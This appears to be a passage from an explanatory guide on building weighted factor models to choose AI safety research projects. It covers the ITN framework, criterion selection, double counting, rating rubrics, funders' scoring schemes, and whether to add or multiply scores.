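# Weighted factor models and decision matrices for choosing AI safety research projects

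## What a weighted factor model is and what it replaces

A weighted factor model is a table for choosing among options using several criteria. The user scores each option on each criterion, gives each criterion a weight, and combines the weighted scores into one number per option. People have used these tables to choose which charity to found, which applicant to hire and which flat to buy. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, researchers and small organisations use them to decide which project to do next.

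The obvious alternative is the ITN product, the best-known formula from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The formula multiplies a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness to estimate the value of extra work on it. It suits choices between whole problems, such as malaria and nuclear war. A group with six months and four project ideas faces a narrower choice, and the formula leaves out several things the group cares about.

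### Options, criteria, scores and weights

An option is one of the things to choose between, here a research project. A criterion is one respect in which every option gets a score, such as the chance that the project succeeds. A weight sets how much a given difference on one criterion counts against differences on the others. If an option has scores x₁ to xₙ and the criteria have weights w₁ to wₙ, its total is

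S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

When the weights in a weighted sum add up to one, the result is the weighted arithmetic mean, which stays on the same scale as the scores. *Weighted factor models*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, describes this mean as the usual way to combine the scores into one. Some users multiply the scores instead, and the choice between the two methods is disputed and has its own literature.

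Take an invented example. Three researchers have six months and four candidate projects:

- Project A is a test set for whether AI models report their reasoning truthfully.
- Project B is a new interpretability method, meaning a way of reading a model's internal workings, for detecting deception.
- Project C replicates a published result in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue the goals their developers intend.
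- Project D is a theory paper on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly.

The group scores each project from 0 to 10 on four criteria, with the weights in the column heads.

| Project | Impact if it succeeds (0.40) | Tractability (0.25) | Neglectedness (0.15) | Team fit (0.20) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: truthful-reasoning test set | 6 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 6.35 |
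| C: replication | 4 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6.30 |
| B: interpretability method | 9 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 6.00 |
| D: oversight theory | 7 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5.60 |

For project A, the sum is 0.40 × 6 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.20 × 8 = 2.40 + 1.75 + 0.60 + 1.60 = 6.35.

The weights set how much of one factor offsets another. One point of impact offsets two points of team fit, because 0.40 is twice 0.20. A scores two points higher than C on impact and one higher on fit, worth 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00. C scores two points higher on tractability and three higher on neglectedness, worth 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95. A therefore leads by only 0.05, which is a weak basis for committing six months of work.

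One option dominates another if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The British government's manual *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) puts the check for dominance before any weighing, since a group can normally drop a dominated option without deciding on weights. Here no project dominates any other, so the order depends entirely on the trade-offs between criteria. *Multi-criteria analysis* calls such methods compensatory, because a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Project B gets 2 for tractability, meaning the group expects it to fail, but still finishes ahead of D because it gets 9 for impact.

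The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, points out that the differences between totals are meaningful but their ratios are not. The table therefore supports the claim that A is much closer to C than to D, but not the claim that A is 13% better than D. If the group had used a scale from 1 to 11 and raised every score by one, every total would have risen by one and every gap would have stayed the same, but A's advantage over D would have shrunk from 13% to 11%, although nothing about the projects had changed.

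### The ITN product

The ITN product does have a meaningful ratio scale, and that is its main attraction. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the three factors around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the grantmaking project that became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, worked out a quantitative version in late 2014. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours then took it up and renamed importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* starts from the quantity that matters, the good done by one more person or dollar. Since that is hard to estimate in one go, it splits the quantity into three ratios:

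- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage growth in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage growth in resources ÷ one more person or dollar

Multiplying the factors cancels the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage growth in resources, because each appears in one numerator and one denominator. The result is the good done per additional person or dollar.

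For example, suppose the world loses 100 million years of healthy life to a problem each year, people spend $100 million a year on it, and doubling that spending would solve 1% of it. Scale is then 1 million healthy years per percentage point solved. Solvability is 1% solved per 100% more resources, or 0.01. Neglectedness is the 0.000001% by which one extra dollar raises spending. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 healthy years per dollar, or one healthy year for $100.

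In practice, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale where two more points mean ten times as much. The problem above gets 12 for scale, 4 for solvability and 6 for neglectedness, for a total of 22. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities, so the total still represents a product, even though the method looks like a weighted factor model with equal weights. The total is also very rough, so 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when two problems are at least four points apart, a factor of 100, and treats gaps of three or less as a close call.

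Splitting the ratio is useful because people can look up how much money a field gets and can at least argue about what doubling it would achieve, whereas nobody can look up how much good the marginal dollar does. *Against neglectedness* (2017), an essay posted on the EA Forum under the name Arepo, objects that if the middle terms cancel, their real values cannot matter, and one might as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in a fantasy series. The algebra is right, but the objection seems to miss the reason for splitting the ratio. The essay also makes a stronger objection. If nobody works on a problem yet, any effort is an infinite percentage increase, so neither solvability nor neglectedness has a usable value. This hardly ever happens with whole problems, and 80,000 Hours assumes at least $1 million of existing effort unless a thorough search shows otherwise. But it is normal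 for single projects, because a group usually proposes a project because nobody else is doing it.

### What happens when the unit is a project

In an early use of the three factors on AI safety, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) gave twelve research areas one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, published in June 2022. Honest AI, meaning models that assert only what they hold to be true, got three, three and two dots respectively. Transparency, the attempt to understand what goes on inside models, got three, one and one, because the area already had plenty of funding and, in their view, its researchers had missed the goals they set. Machine learning for defence against cyberattacks got two, three and three.

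The dots describe the field as it stood in 2022, and Woodside and Hendrycks expected honest AI to become less neglected soon. The dots do little to help choose between areas, since nine of the twelve have the top mark for importance and none has the bottom one. The pair do not multiply the dots. Doing so would tie honest AI with cyberdefence at 18, but that tie would be hard to interpret because the scale doesn't define how much more a third dot means than a second. Woodside and Hendrycks decline to name a best area because they think the field should diversify.

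The more basic limit is that the dots are given to whole areas rather than to individual projects. In the invented example, projects A and B could both count as work on honest AI, so both would get the same dots, yet the group rates their tractability 7 and 2. Dickens (2016) argues in *Evaluation Frameworks* that the three factors assess problems, while people mostly choose between solutions. A reply under his essay, written on behalf of 80,000 Hours, objects that donors ultimately back people and organisations, and that because organisations change their plans, it is safer to back one in a good area, where the neighbouring opportunities are good too. That seems right for a donor or for someone choosing a career, but it helps much less when three particular people are deciding what to do until the summer.

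Those three people will want to know at least four things that the product leaves out.

**Team fit.** 80,000 Hours treats a person's suitability for a problem as a bonus of zero to four points on top of the three factors. Its scale is logarithmic, so the bonus can multiply the result by up to 100 and outweigh careful scoring of the other factors. *Against neglectedness* proposes rating pairings of a person with a cause, rather than adding fit as a separate bonus, because a few unusually suited people do a disproportionate share of the solving. Woodside and Hendrycks mention fit only when they remark that good work on moral decision-making in AI calls for a course or two in ethics, which few machine-learning researchers have taken. They don't adjust the area's tractability rating for the person considering it.

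The product is a rate, the good done per unit of effort, and it works best when each extra unit of effort adds a bit more progress. Many research projects don't progress that way. *Against neglectedness* describes problems that yield little or nothing until someone puts the last piece in place, and developing a new interpretability method may well be one. If project B needs nine months and a group has only six, the group could end up with two thirds of a method and no result, even if the project's estimated good per month was high.

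**Risk of harm.** Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable in general, which can bring the danger closer. Woodside and Hendrycks restrict their list to areas where researchers can avoid this effect, and they discuss it for each area under a separate heading but leave it out of the dot ratings. If expected harm were subtracted from "good done", a serious objection to a project would show up only as a slightly lower number.

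**Learning.** A replication may teach a new team how a method works even if the result is dull. 80,000 Hours lets information about which problems matter count toward scale, but for choosing a job it lists the value of information as a separate consideration, along with the skills and contacts a person gains. Dickens prefers to estimate the value of learning and include it in the total, though he sees a good case for making it a separate input.

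Dickens's remedy is to skip the three factors once one knows enough to estimate directly how much good the next dollar or hour would do. This cost-effectiveness estimate, in real units, would be better than either tool if one could get it. He bases his on an organisation's track record and the strength of the evidence behind it. A new research project has no track record, and 80,000 Hours lists original research among the cases where this kind of analysis is extremely hard, because no one knows how long a discovery will take. According to the Government Analysis Function, British officials making public spending decisions may use multi-criteria scoring only to narrow a long list of options, and must use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist. A research group often has to make its final choice without that later analysis.

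So the weighted factor model mostly provides a method where there was none, rather than improving on an existing one. Three of the four columns in the invented example are the ITN factors, lightly renamed, and the fourth is team fit. A group worried about harm or project length can add a column for each. The drawback is that the total has no unit. In the ITN product, neglectedness converts a dollar into a percentage increase in resources. In the weighted sum, it has a weight of 0.15 because the group chose that number, so project A's 6.35 doesn't measure a quantity of anything specific.

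### Where the tool came from

The idea is much older than effective altruism. In 1772 Benjamin Franklin described his decision method in a letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who had a hard decision to make. Steuer and Zionts's *Short MCDM History* says that Franklin listed the arguments for a decision on one side of a sheet and those against on the other, then struck out arguments of equal importance until only one side had any left. The method uses no numbers, but judging that two arguments are equally important means judging their weights.

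The numbers came from operations research and decision theory in the twentieth century. In the 1940s and 1950s, John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage set out what consistent choice under uncertainty requires, but their theory gave little practical help to someone with many conflicting objectives. *Multi-criteria analysis* credits the breakthrough to Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Their method combined a table of how each option performs on each criterion, procedures for testing whether the criteria are independent of one another, and ways of estimating a formula that turns the table into one number. The formula could build in uncertainty and let criteria interact. For everyday use, the manual recommends leaving both out, which reduces the formula to a weighted sum. The weighted sum is valid only if the trade-off a person would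 accept between two criteria does not depend on how the option does on a third. The wider field is now called multi-criteria decision analysis, the "MCDA" of the civil service guide.

Effective-altruist organisations adopted the simple version. One example is *Weighted Factor Modelling*, from Charity Entrepreneurship, a British charity that helps people found new charities. Peter Hurford first wrote it for the EA Forum, and it was updated in 2022. It does not present the method as new, but calls it "quite underused". Its tables have three to twelve criteria and combine figures, such as a population count, with subjective scores out of ten. They are part of a ten-step process of scoring options quickly by intuition, researching them briefly, scoring them again, looking more closely at the leaders, and repeating until confident. This is much easier to run than Keeney and Raiffa's procedure,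 partly because it doesn't test whether the criteria are independent.

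## Choosing the criteria and writing the rating scales

Charity Entrepreneurship thinks picking the factors is probably the hardest part of building a weighted factor model. When its founders were deciding which charity to start, they spent one month of a six-month project on the criteria alone. Three researchers with six months for the research itself can't spare a month for this. But an afternoon spent choosing criteria will probably improve their decision more than an afternoon spent arguing about whether project A deserves a 6 or a 7 for impact, because a badly chosen criterion distorts every project's score.

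### What makes a criterion usable

Each criterion has to be relevant to the goal, so the group has to write the goal down first. Charity Entrepreneurship's example of an irrelevant column is the number of letters in an intervention's name. A less obvious case is "chance of acceptance at a top conference", which a research group might well include without asking why. That column belongs in the table if one aim is to get a junior member into a PhD programme, but otherwise it is at best a rough stand-in for quality.

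Each criterion also has to apply to every option. "Improvement over the best existing test set" works for project A but doesn't apply to project D, the theory paper. More general wording, such as "improvement over the best existing answer to the same question", often fixes this.

A criterion is also only useful if the projects' scores on it differ. Suppose the group adds a column for relevance to AI safety with a weight of 0.20, shrinks the other weights by a fifth to make room, and gives all four projects an 8. Every total becomes 0.8 times the old one plus 1.6, so A gets 6.68, C 6.64, B 6.40 and D 6.08. The order stays the same and every gap shrinks by a fifth, so the extra work just makes the projects look more alike than they are. The group needs its longlist, the full set of ideas it collected before scoring any, to check whether a criterion separates the options.

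Finally, someone has to be able to score the criterion before the decision is due. Charity Entrepreneurship points out that a criterion that takes ten years to score is no help with a decision due in a month. AI safety groups would like to score projects on how they change the probability of catastrophe, but nobody can do that in an afternoon with any confidence. They usually have to score a more immediate outcome instead, such as whether a named team at an AI company would use the result. Such outcomes are easier to score but inevitably less relevant.

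### Double counting

The remaining test is that no two criteria should measure the same thing. Suppose one of the researchers proposes a fifth column, "feasibility", with the same weight as tractability. Nobody can say exactly how the two differ, so every project gets the same score on both. The weights now add up to 1.25, so the researchers divide the totals by 1.25 to return them to the 0–10 scale.

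| Project | Tractability | Feasibility | Original total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: replication | 9 | 9 | 6.30 | 6.84 |
| A: truthful-reasoning test set | 7 | 7 | 6.35 | 6.48 |
| D: oversight theory | 4 | 4 | 5.60 | 5.28 |
| B: interpretability method | 2 | 2 | 6.00 | 5.20 |

C overtakes A, and D overtakes B. Counting tractability under two names has unintentionally raised its total weight from 25% to 40% and lowered the weight of impact from 40% to 32%.

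Overlap between real criteria can be hard to spot. Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) includes a criterion for AI safety grants on how far a project reduces existential risk from AI, with a focus on significant advances within short timelines. Another criterion is whether the project can make meaningful progress in the short time left before AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. If reviewers scored these separately and added the scores, a slow project would lose points twice for being slow.

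Two criteria can be correlated without overlapping. For instance, easy projects may tend to be crowded, but a group can still care about ease and crowding for different reasons. To check for overlap, the group can imagine two projects with the same score on the first criterion and ask why anyone would prefer the one that scores higher on the second. If nobody can give a reason, the matrix needs only one of the two criteria.

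Careful definitions prevent much of this double counting. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, separates three familiar factors in its *Assessment Criteria*. Impact is how important the results would be if the team carried out the project successfully. Tractability is how likely the team is to do so. Neglectedness depends on how likely very similar work is to happen soon without the grant. If a group instead scored impact as "the difference this project will make", that score would already allow for failure and for similar work by others, and the tractability and neglectedness scores would count both again.

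Definitions only help if scorers follow them. In MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 researchers with AI safety mentors in each cohort, mentors rate their fellows on four dimensions. When MATS (2026) analysed those ratings, a single factor accounted for 60–70% of the variation. MATS describes this as a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences every separate score. Four scores given this way provide little more information than one.

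### Splitting a criterion gives it more weight

Dividing a criterion into parts can distort the weights even when the parts don't overlap. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the attributes in value trees, which are diagrams that divide a goal into objectives and the objectives into attributes. Each tree had three objectives, specified by three to six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts that the tree set out in more detail, although the amount of detail shouldn't change how much an objective matters. This splitting bias appeared with several weighting techniques, but it was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options than when people weighted the attributes separately. Weber et al. attribute the bias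 to attention, since a detailed attribute comes to mind more easily.

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) offer a later, more mechanical explanation in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. They conjecture that people first divide the weight evenly and then adjust too little towards what they really think. Suppose the group splits tractability into speed of feedback, access to computing power and length of project, which makes six columns in all. An even division gives these three parts half of the total weight. Someone who thinks tractability deserves 0.25, but moves only halfway there from 0.5, gives it 0.375.

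The practical solution is to weight each criterion as a whole, then divide that weight among its parts. MATS built its 2026 score for applicants to its empirical research track this way. According to MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, technical execution gets 0.35 of the total, which the programme divides 50/30/20 among machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. If Jacobi and Hobbs are right, people will still lean towards equal weights, both among the criteria and among the parts of each one, but adding a fourth technical skill would no longer raise the weight of technical skill as a whole.

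### Conditions that no score can offset

A criterion with a weight of 0.15 can lower a project's total score by at most 1.5 points out of 10. That limit is reasonable for neglectedness but makes no sense for ethics approval. For each proposed criterion, the group can ask whether high enough scores on the others would persuade it to go ahead with a project that fails this one. If not, the criterion should be a pass-or-fail condition, and any project that fails it should be removed from the matrix.

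Project A, the truthful-reasoning test set, needs models whose reasoning the group can read. Without them, the group can't do the project, so its score of 6.35 doesn't matter. A usable access condition includes a deadline, for example "we have access, or a written promise of it, by the end of week three".

**Ethics.** A study with human participants may need formal approval, which can arrive after the decision. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) handles such cases individually in its Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, and either lets funding start conditionally or makes the applicant wait (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). A small group can likewise mark a project "not yet", provided it also decides how long to wait.

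**Speeding up dangerous capabilities.** This risk is harder to judge because it is a matter of degree. According to *Our grantmaking process*, the managers of the ARM Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from AI, try to screen out grants with a sufficiently high probability of large downside risks. They worry most about work that could make AI progress significantly faster. The Cooperative AI Foundation instead includes risk as one of its five criteria and also considers how well applicants manage it. A group can do both by excluding severe risks and scoring the rest. It matters more that the group writes down the limit before it scores anything, because otherwise it will be tempted to set the limit so that its favourite project passes. One workable limit is to exclude any project whose method the group would be unwilling to publish in full.

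A condition can reject a project over a small difference. If projects must fit into six months, one that needs an extra week fails, while one that needs the full six months is not penalized. So a group should have few conditions, and should send a project with a fixable failure back for redesign. It should also recognize which requirements are only preferences. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals, in the copy published by Granted AI, treats its list of subject areas as a preference and relevance to catastrophic risks from AI as a condition. The funder will consider exceptional proposals outside the listed areas if they are relevant to those risks.

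A scored criterion can also decide the outcome on its own. Reviewers at MEL, a funder of development research, score proposals from 1 to 5 on each criterion, but a low score for logistical viability may sink a proposal whatever its other scores. Under a similar rule for tractability, Project B could be rejected for its score of 2. The ARM Fund might not reject it for that, since its managers accept a high risk of failure when success would be valuable enough. The three researchers have to decide whether a low tractability score should be enough to rule out a project.

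### Writing levels that people can check

A rubric defines what each score on a criterion means. A useful definition describes something that a second person could look up or ask to see. "7 = highly tractable" only replaces a number with an adjective, and two people can agree on the adjective while picturing quite different projects. A draft rubric from the GitLab Foundation (2023), which is not an AI safety funder, gives checkable definitions for five levels of prior evidence. At the lowest level, no relevant studies exist, and the levels near the top require several rigorous studies showing that a similar intervention works.

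Experienced reviewers' complaints are another good source of levels. Granted AI's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP*, a copy of a call from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, includes common reasons why proposals fail, among them faults that anyone can check for in a two-page plan. Some applicants write "we will explore…" where they should name concrete experiments, analyses and baselines. Others propose a benchmark without a credible argument that it measures what they intend, or don't state what anyone would learn if the project failed.

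MATS has mixed the two styles. In a survey for its winter 2023–24 programme, it asked scholars to rate their own research taste out of 10, and it defined those ratings by behaviour. A 5 meant that they could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a better direction, and a 3 meant that they were often unsure when to give up on a direction. For technical depth, a 10 meant only "world class".

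Before writing levels for tractability, the group has to settle what the word covers. In the invented table, team fit has its own column, so tractability should describe the project in the hands of any competent team of three with the same resources. A full rubric could look like this, with each project getting the highest level whose description it meets:

| Score | What the group can point to |
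|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody can name a first experiment or a first step of the argument. |
| 1 | There is a first step, but most of the later steps have no known method. |
| 2 | The plan names a method for every step but one, and the project can't succeed without that one. |
| 3 | The plan names a method for every step, but nobody has made the hardest step work on any problem. |
| 4 | A published result shows the hardest step working on a simpler or related problem. |
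| 5 | Published results show each step working on a comparable problem, though never all together. |
| 6 | As for 5, and a dated plan finishes within five months, leaving one spare. |
| 7 | As for 6, and a trial of a week or less has made the hardest step work on a small case. |
| 8 | As for 7, and a small version of the whole project has run from start to finish. |
| 9 | Another team has finished nearly the same project with similar resources in six months or less, and its code and data are available. |
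| 10 | As for 9, and a trial run has already reproduced one of the main results. |

Project B gets 2 because it depends on confirming that a pattern inside a model really is deception, and nobody knows how to do that. D gets 4 because someone has proved a simpler case. A gets 7 because a week-long trial succeeded, and C gets 9 because the original researchers released all their materials.

This rubric favours replications over new ideas, because it measures evidence that a project will work and new ideas have less of it. Some of this bias is fair, since new ideas fail more often, but some of it arises only because nobody has looked for the evidence yet. The group could partly correct this by running the trials that levels 7, 8 and 10 depend on before deciding.

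The other weakness is that the steps may not be equally valuable. A weighted sum gives the same value to a move from 2 to 4 as to a move from 7 to 9. If the group thinks the first move raises the chance of success from 10% to 35% and the second from 75% to 85%, the first should count for more. The group can fix this by writing an estimated chance of success beside each level and using that, rescaled to 0–10, as the score.

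### Sherburn's eleven heuristics

Few individual researchers have published their criteria for choosing projects. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (Orpheus16 and danesherbs, 2023) lists the questions that Dane Sherburn uses to choose between projects, drawn from his time as a scholar in SERI MATS (now MATS). The list has no weights or scales. Turning it into a weighted factor model requires sorting the questions by type, and a reasonable sorting gives five conditions a project must meet, four criteria to score and two duplicates.

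| Heuristic | Question, shortened | Use in a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Impact | Is there a believable story in which this reduces existential risk from AI? | Scored |
| 2. Clarity | Can I explain the core question in a few sentences? | Condition |
| 3. Relevance of approach | Could any of the possible results change my mind? | Scored |
| 4. Mentorship | Can my mentor, or someone I could find, give meaningful guidance? | Condition |
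| 5. Feedback loops | Will I know within a day or a week whether it is working? | Scored |
| 6. Efficiency | How quickly can I run experiments? | Duplicate of 5 |
| 7. Resources | Can I get the data, models, computing power and money, and how soon? | Condition |
| 8. Excitement | Do I feel energised about it? | Scored |
| 9. Timespan | Does it fit the time I am willing to give it? | Condition |
| 10. Downsides | Could it advance capabilities and increase the risk? | Condition |
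| 11. Leaveability | Can I easily drop it if it fails or something better turns up? | Mostly a duplicate of 5 |

Efficiency duplicates feedback because both depend on the same facts. Sherburn's example is using pretrained models instead of fine-tuning new ones, which makes experiments run 10 to 100 times faster and so gives earlier feedback. Whether leaveability also duplicates feedback is more debatable. Being free to quit is most useful to someone who finds out early that the project is failing, and that depends on feedback. But a promise to a co-author or a funder can make a project hard to leave even if its problems are found early, so a group with such promises should score leaveability separately.

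With equal weights on all eleven criteria, impact would make up 9% of the total score. Feedback, efficiency, resources and timespan, which all concern how smoothly the work will go, would together make up 36%. Sherburn surely doesn't weight them this way himself.

The first heuristic has a stricter version. Sherburn suggests estimating how many "microdooms" a project averts, each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of existential catastrophe. One commenter doubted that a solo project would ever avert a whole microdoom and proposed nanodooms, which are a thousand times smaller. Another calculated that averting one nanodoom would still save an expected eight lives among people now alive. Estimating a project's impact this way would give a cost-effectiveness estimate, if anyone could do it credibly for a six-month project.

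The third heuristic would be the most useful addition to the invented table. If the three researchers are already 95% sure that the result in project C will replicate, they stand to learn little from it, and none of their four columns would show that. Sherburn's list of eleven questions also omits whether someone else is about to do the same work.

### What funders and training programmes score

Several AI safety funders and MATS have published what they look for. Most of them do not publish a formula.

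UK AISI's Alignment Project comes closest to using its criteria purely as conditions. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first go through eligibility and due-diligence checks. Reviewers then judge relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether the work has tangible outputs that someone can use) and the capacity of the team and its budget. An application must pass all five, so strength on one criterion can't make up for failing another, though UK AISI also describes its evaluation as holistic and lets some funders in its coalition add their own scores. Project C, second in the invented table, would probably fail on innovation, because the guidance calls for originality beyond incremental improvements to existing work. Project B would probably fail on feasibility. The guidance considers the budget under both feasibility and capacity, but this double counting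 does no harm because passing the same test twice doesn't change the result.

According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The fund is now closed, and the institute considered a similar programme in 2026 unlikely. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, the institute also wants its smaller Challenge Fund to support research that would not happen without the money, so neglectedness is close to a requirement.

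The Cooperative AI Foundation's regular criteria are impact, tractability, neglectedness, risk and cost-effectiveness, with no published scale or weights. Its 2026 joint call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, has eight considerations, which reviewers weigh holistically. The call replaces neglectedness with "philanthropic fit", meaning a clear reason why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, which is easier to argue about than what other people will do next year. It also has no separate item for the risk of harm.

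Managers at the ARM Fund, whose team earlier made grants under the Long-Term Future Fund, score each grant as a whole. One manager investigates an application, writes an assessment and scores the grant from −5 to +5. Other managers read the assessment and add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Managers consider track record, theory of change and the value of information but don't score them separately. Negative scores let a manager record that a grant would do harm, which a scale from 0 to 10 would not allow. A grant can still pass when one manager expects harm. Scores of 5, 5, 4 and −3 average 2.75, enough to pass a threshold of 2.5, so the fund also needs its separate screen for large downside risks.

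Halfway through the research phase in winter 2023–24, MATS required every scholar to submit a research plan. Ten former scholars graded the plans by adding points for the threat model (up to 20), the theory of change (40) and the planned activities and outputs (40). The median total was 76. Because the points were added, a plan with no threat model could still have scored 80 with full marks elsewhere. For applicants in 2026, MATS combined addition with multiplication. It multiplied the research skills score by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the work, then calculated a weighted sum of research skills (0.50), technical execution (0.35) and soft skills (0.15).

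| Programme | What reviewers score or judge | Published scale | How they combine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | Five criteria | Pass or fail | Must pass all five |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, regular grants | Five criteria | None | No published formula |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026 joint call | Eight considerations | None | Holistic judgment |
| ARM Fund | The grant as a whole | −5 to +5 | Average across managers, then a threshold |
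| MATS, research plans | Three parts of the plan | 20, 40 and 40 points | Added |
| MATS, 2026 applicants | Three groups of skills | Weights of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 | Weighted sum with one multiplier |

*Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares MATS's research-plan scores with mentors' ratings of the same fellows in three later cohorts. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. Correlations with later publications were between −0.04 and 0.08. Selective admission narrows the differences between fellows, which tends to weaken any correlation, and the mentors' ratings have the halo problem. Still, correlations this low suggest that the rubric mostly measures something other than what mentors rate or what leads to publications, perhaps the ability to write a plan. MATS changed the rubric for the last of the three cohorts,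 and scores from the new version, the most ambitious in scope, had the lowest correlation with mentors' ratings.

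## Adding scores or multiplying them

In the weighted sum, project B, the new interpretability method, beats project D even though the three researchers expect B to fail. This is odd because a method that fails to detect deception has no impact, however valuable a working one would be. If the group multiplied the scores instead, as in the ITN product, a very low score on one criterion would greatly lower the overall score. But multiplying also has problems, and people who build these models disagree about which rule to use.

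### What adding assumes

A weighted sum assumes that an improvement on one criterion is worth the same whatever the project's scores on the others. Decision analysts call this assumption difference independence. With the group's weights, one more point of tractability adds 0.25 to a project's total, whether success would transform the field or barely matter.

This condition is easy to confuse with a weaker one, preferential independence, which Keeney and Raiffa discussed in their 1976 book. Preferential independence requires only that the trade-offs a person accepts among some criteria don't depend on how the option does on the rest. With three or more criteria, it guarantees that some additive formula will rank the options correctly, but not that adding the raw scores will. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) points out that many published applications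 rely on the stronger condition without mentioning it.

Their example is a person who values a life at its health quality times the square root of its length times a factor for consumption. The trade-off this person accepts between any two of these doesn't depend on the third, so the weaker condition holds. The stronger one fails because better health is worth more to someone who has longer to live. If an analyst asks which level of health is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6, but a sum built from such answers can rank lives in the wrong order. The additive formula that ranks them correctly adds logarithms. Its halfway point is about 0.45, because going from 0.2 to 0.45 multiplies health quality by the same factor as going from 0.45 to 1.

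Research projects behave similarly. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.9 points of expected impact to project B, which scores 9 for impact, but only 0.4 points to project C, which scores 4. The group could pass the weaker test and still get a wrong ranking by adding its scores.

A failure of the weaker condition is easier to notice. According to the Government Analysis Function, the warning sign is a person who won't state a preference because "it depends" on another criterion. If one of the researchers can't say how much neglectedness to give up for better team fit without first knowing whether the project is tractable, the group shouldn't press for a number. Redefining the criteria is usually simpler than finding a more complicated formula. For example, the group might multiply impact by tractability to get a single criterion, expected impact, before adding the other scores.

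Adding weighted scores also works against all-rounders. Tofallis (2014), in *Add or multiply?*, imagines a manager choosing an assistant for skill and personality. One candidate scores 9 for skill and 1 for personality, and another scores the reverse. Suppose a third scores 4 on both. No weights can put the third candidate first, because their weighted average is always 4 and one of the other two always averages at least 5. Multiplying the two scores gives the third candidate 16 and the others 9 each. Tofallis also cites an account from Poland, where a law required more openness about the weights in public tenders. Organisers then found that they had to take either the cheapest and worst offer or the best and most expensive one.

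### The weighted geometric mean

A group can multiply and still keep its weights. The weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With weights that sum to one, the formula is

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

For project A, this gives 6^0.40 × 7^0.25 × 4^0.15 × 8^0.20 = 2.048 × 1.627 × 1.231 × 1.516 = 6.22. A score of zero on any criterion with a positive weight makes the total zero.

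Taking logarithms of both sides turns the product into a sum:

log G = w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + … + wₙ log xₙ

Ranking projects by G gives the same order as ranking them by this weighted sum of logarithms, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm. 80,000 Hours' scores are already logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. A group that uses a scale of that kind should also add its scores, because taking their geometric mean would apply the logarithm twice.

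Tofallis explains that when multiplying scores, a 1% improvement on a criterion with a weight of 0.40 raises the overall score by about 0.4%, whatever units the criterion uses. Doubling every project's impact score would therefore not change the ranking.

In 2024 a researcher who had worked with weighted factor models at Charity Entrepreneurship argued that many of these models should use the geometric mean. His example is a foundation that treats a fictional disease and wants to pick a country. It weights how common the disease is at 30%, the lack of diagnostic tools at 25%, the ease of starting a charity at 20% and the absence of similar charities at 25%.

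| Country | Disease | Lack of tools | Ease of starting | Few similar charities | Weighted sum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saludistan | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7.00 | 0.00 |
| Vitaris Islands | 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 6.80 | 4.74 |
| Astheniland | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6.70 | 6.53 |
| Abiertia | 7 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 6.10 | 5.59 |

If the foundation adds the scores, Saludistan ranks first because it is easy to set up there and no other charity would compete with it, even though nobody there has the disease. Astheniland ranks first under the geometric mean.

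A defender of adding could reply that the foundation forgot a pass-or-fail condition and should have excluded any country without the disease before scoring. That would exclude Saludistan but not the Vitaris Islands, which have hardly any cases and still beat Astheniland in the sum. The foundation could raise the cut-off, but then a country just above it would get full credit for everything else. The geometric mean has no such threshold above zero.

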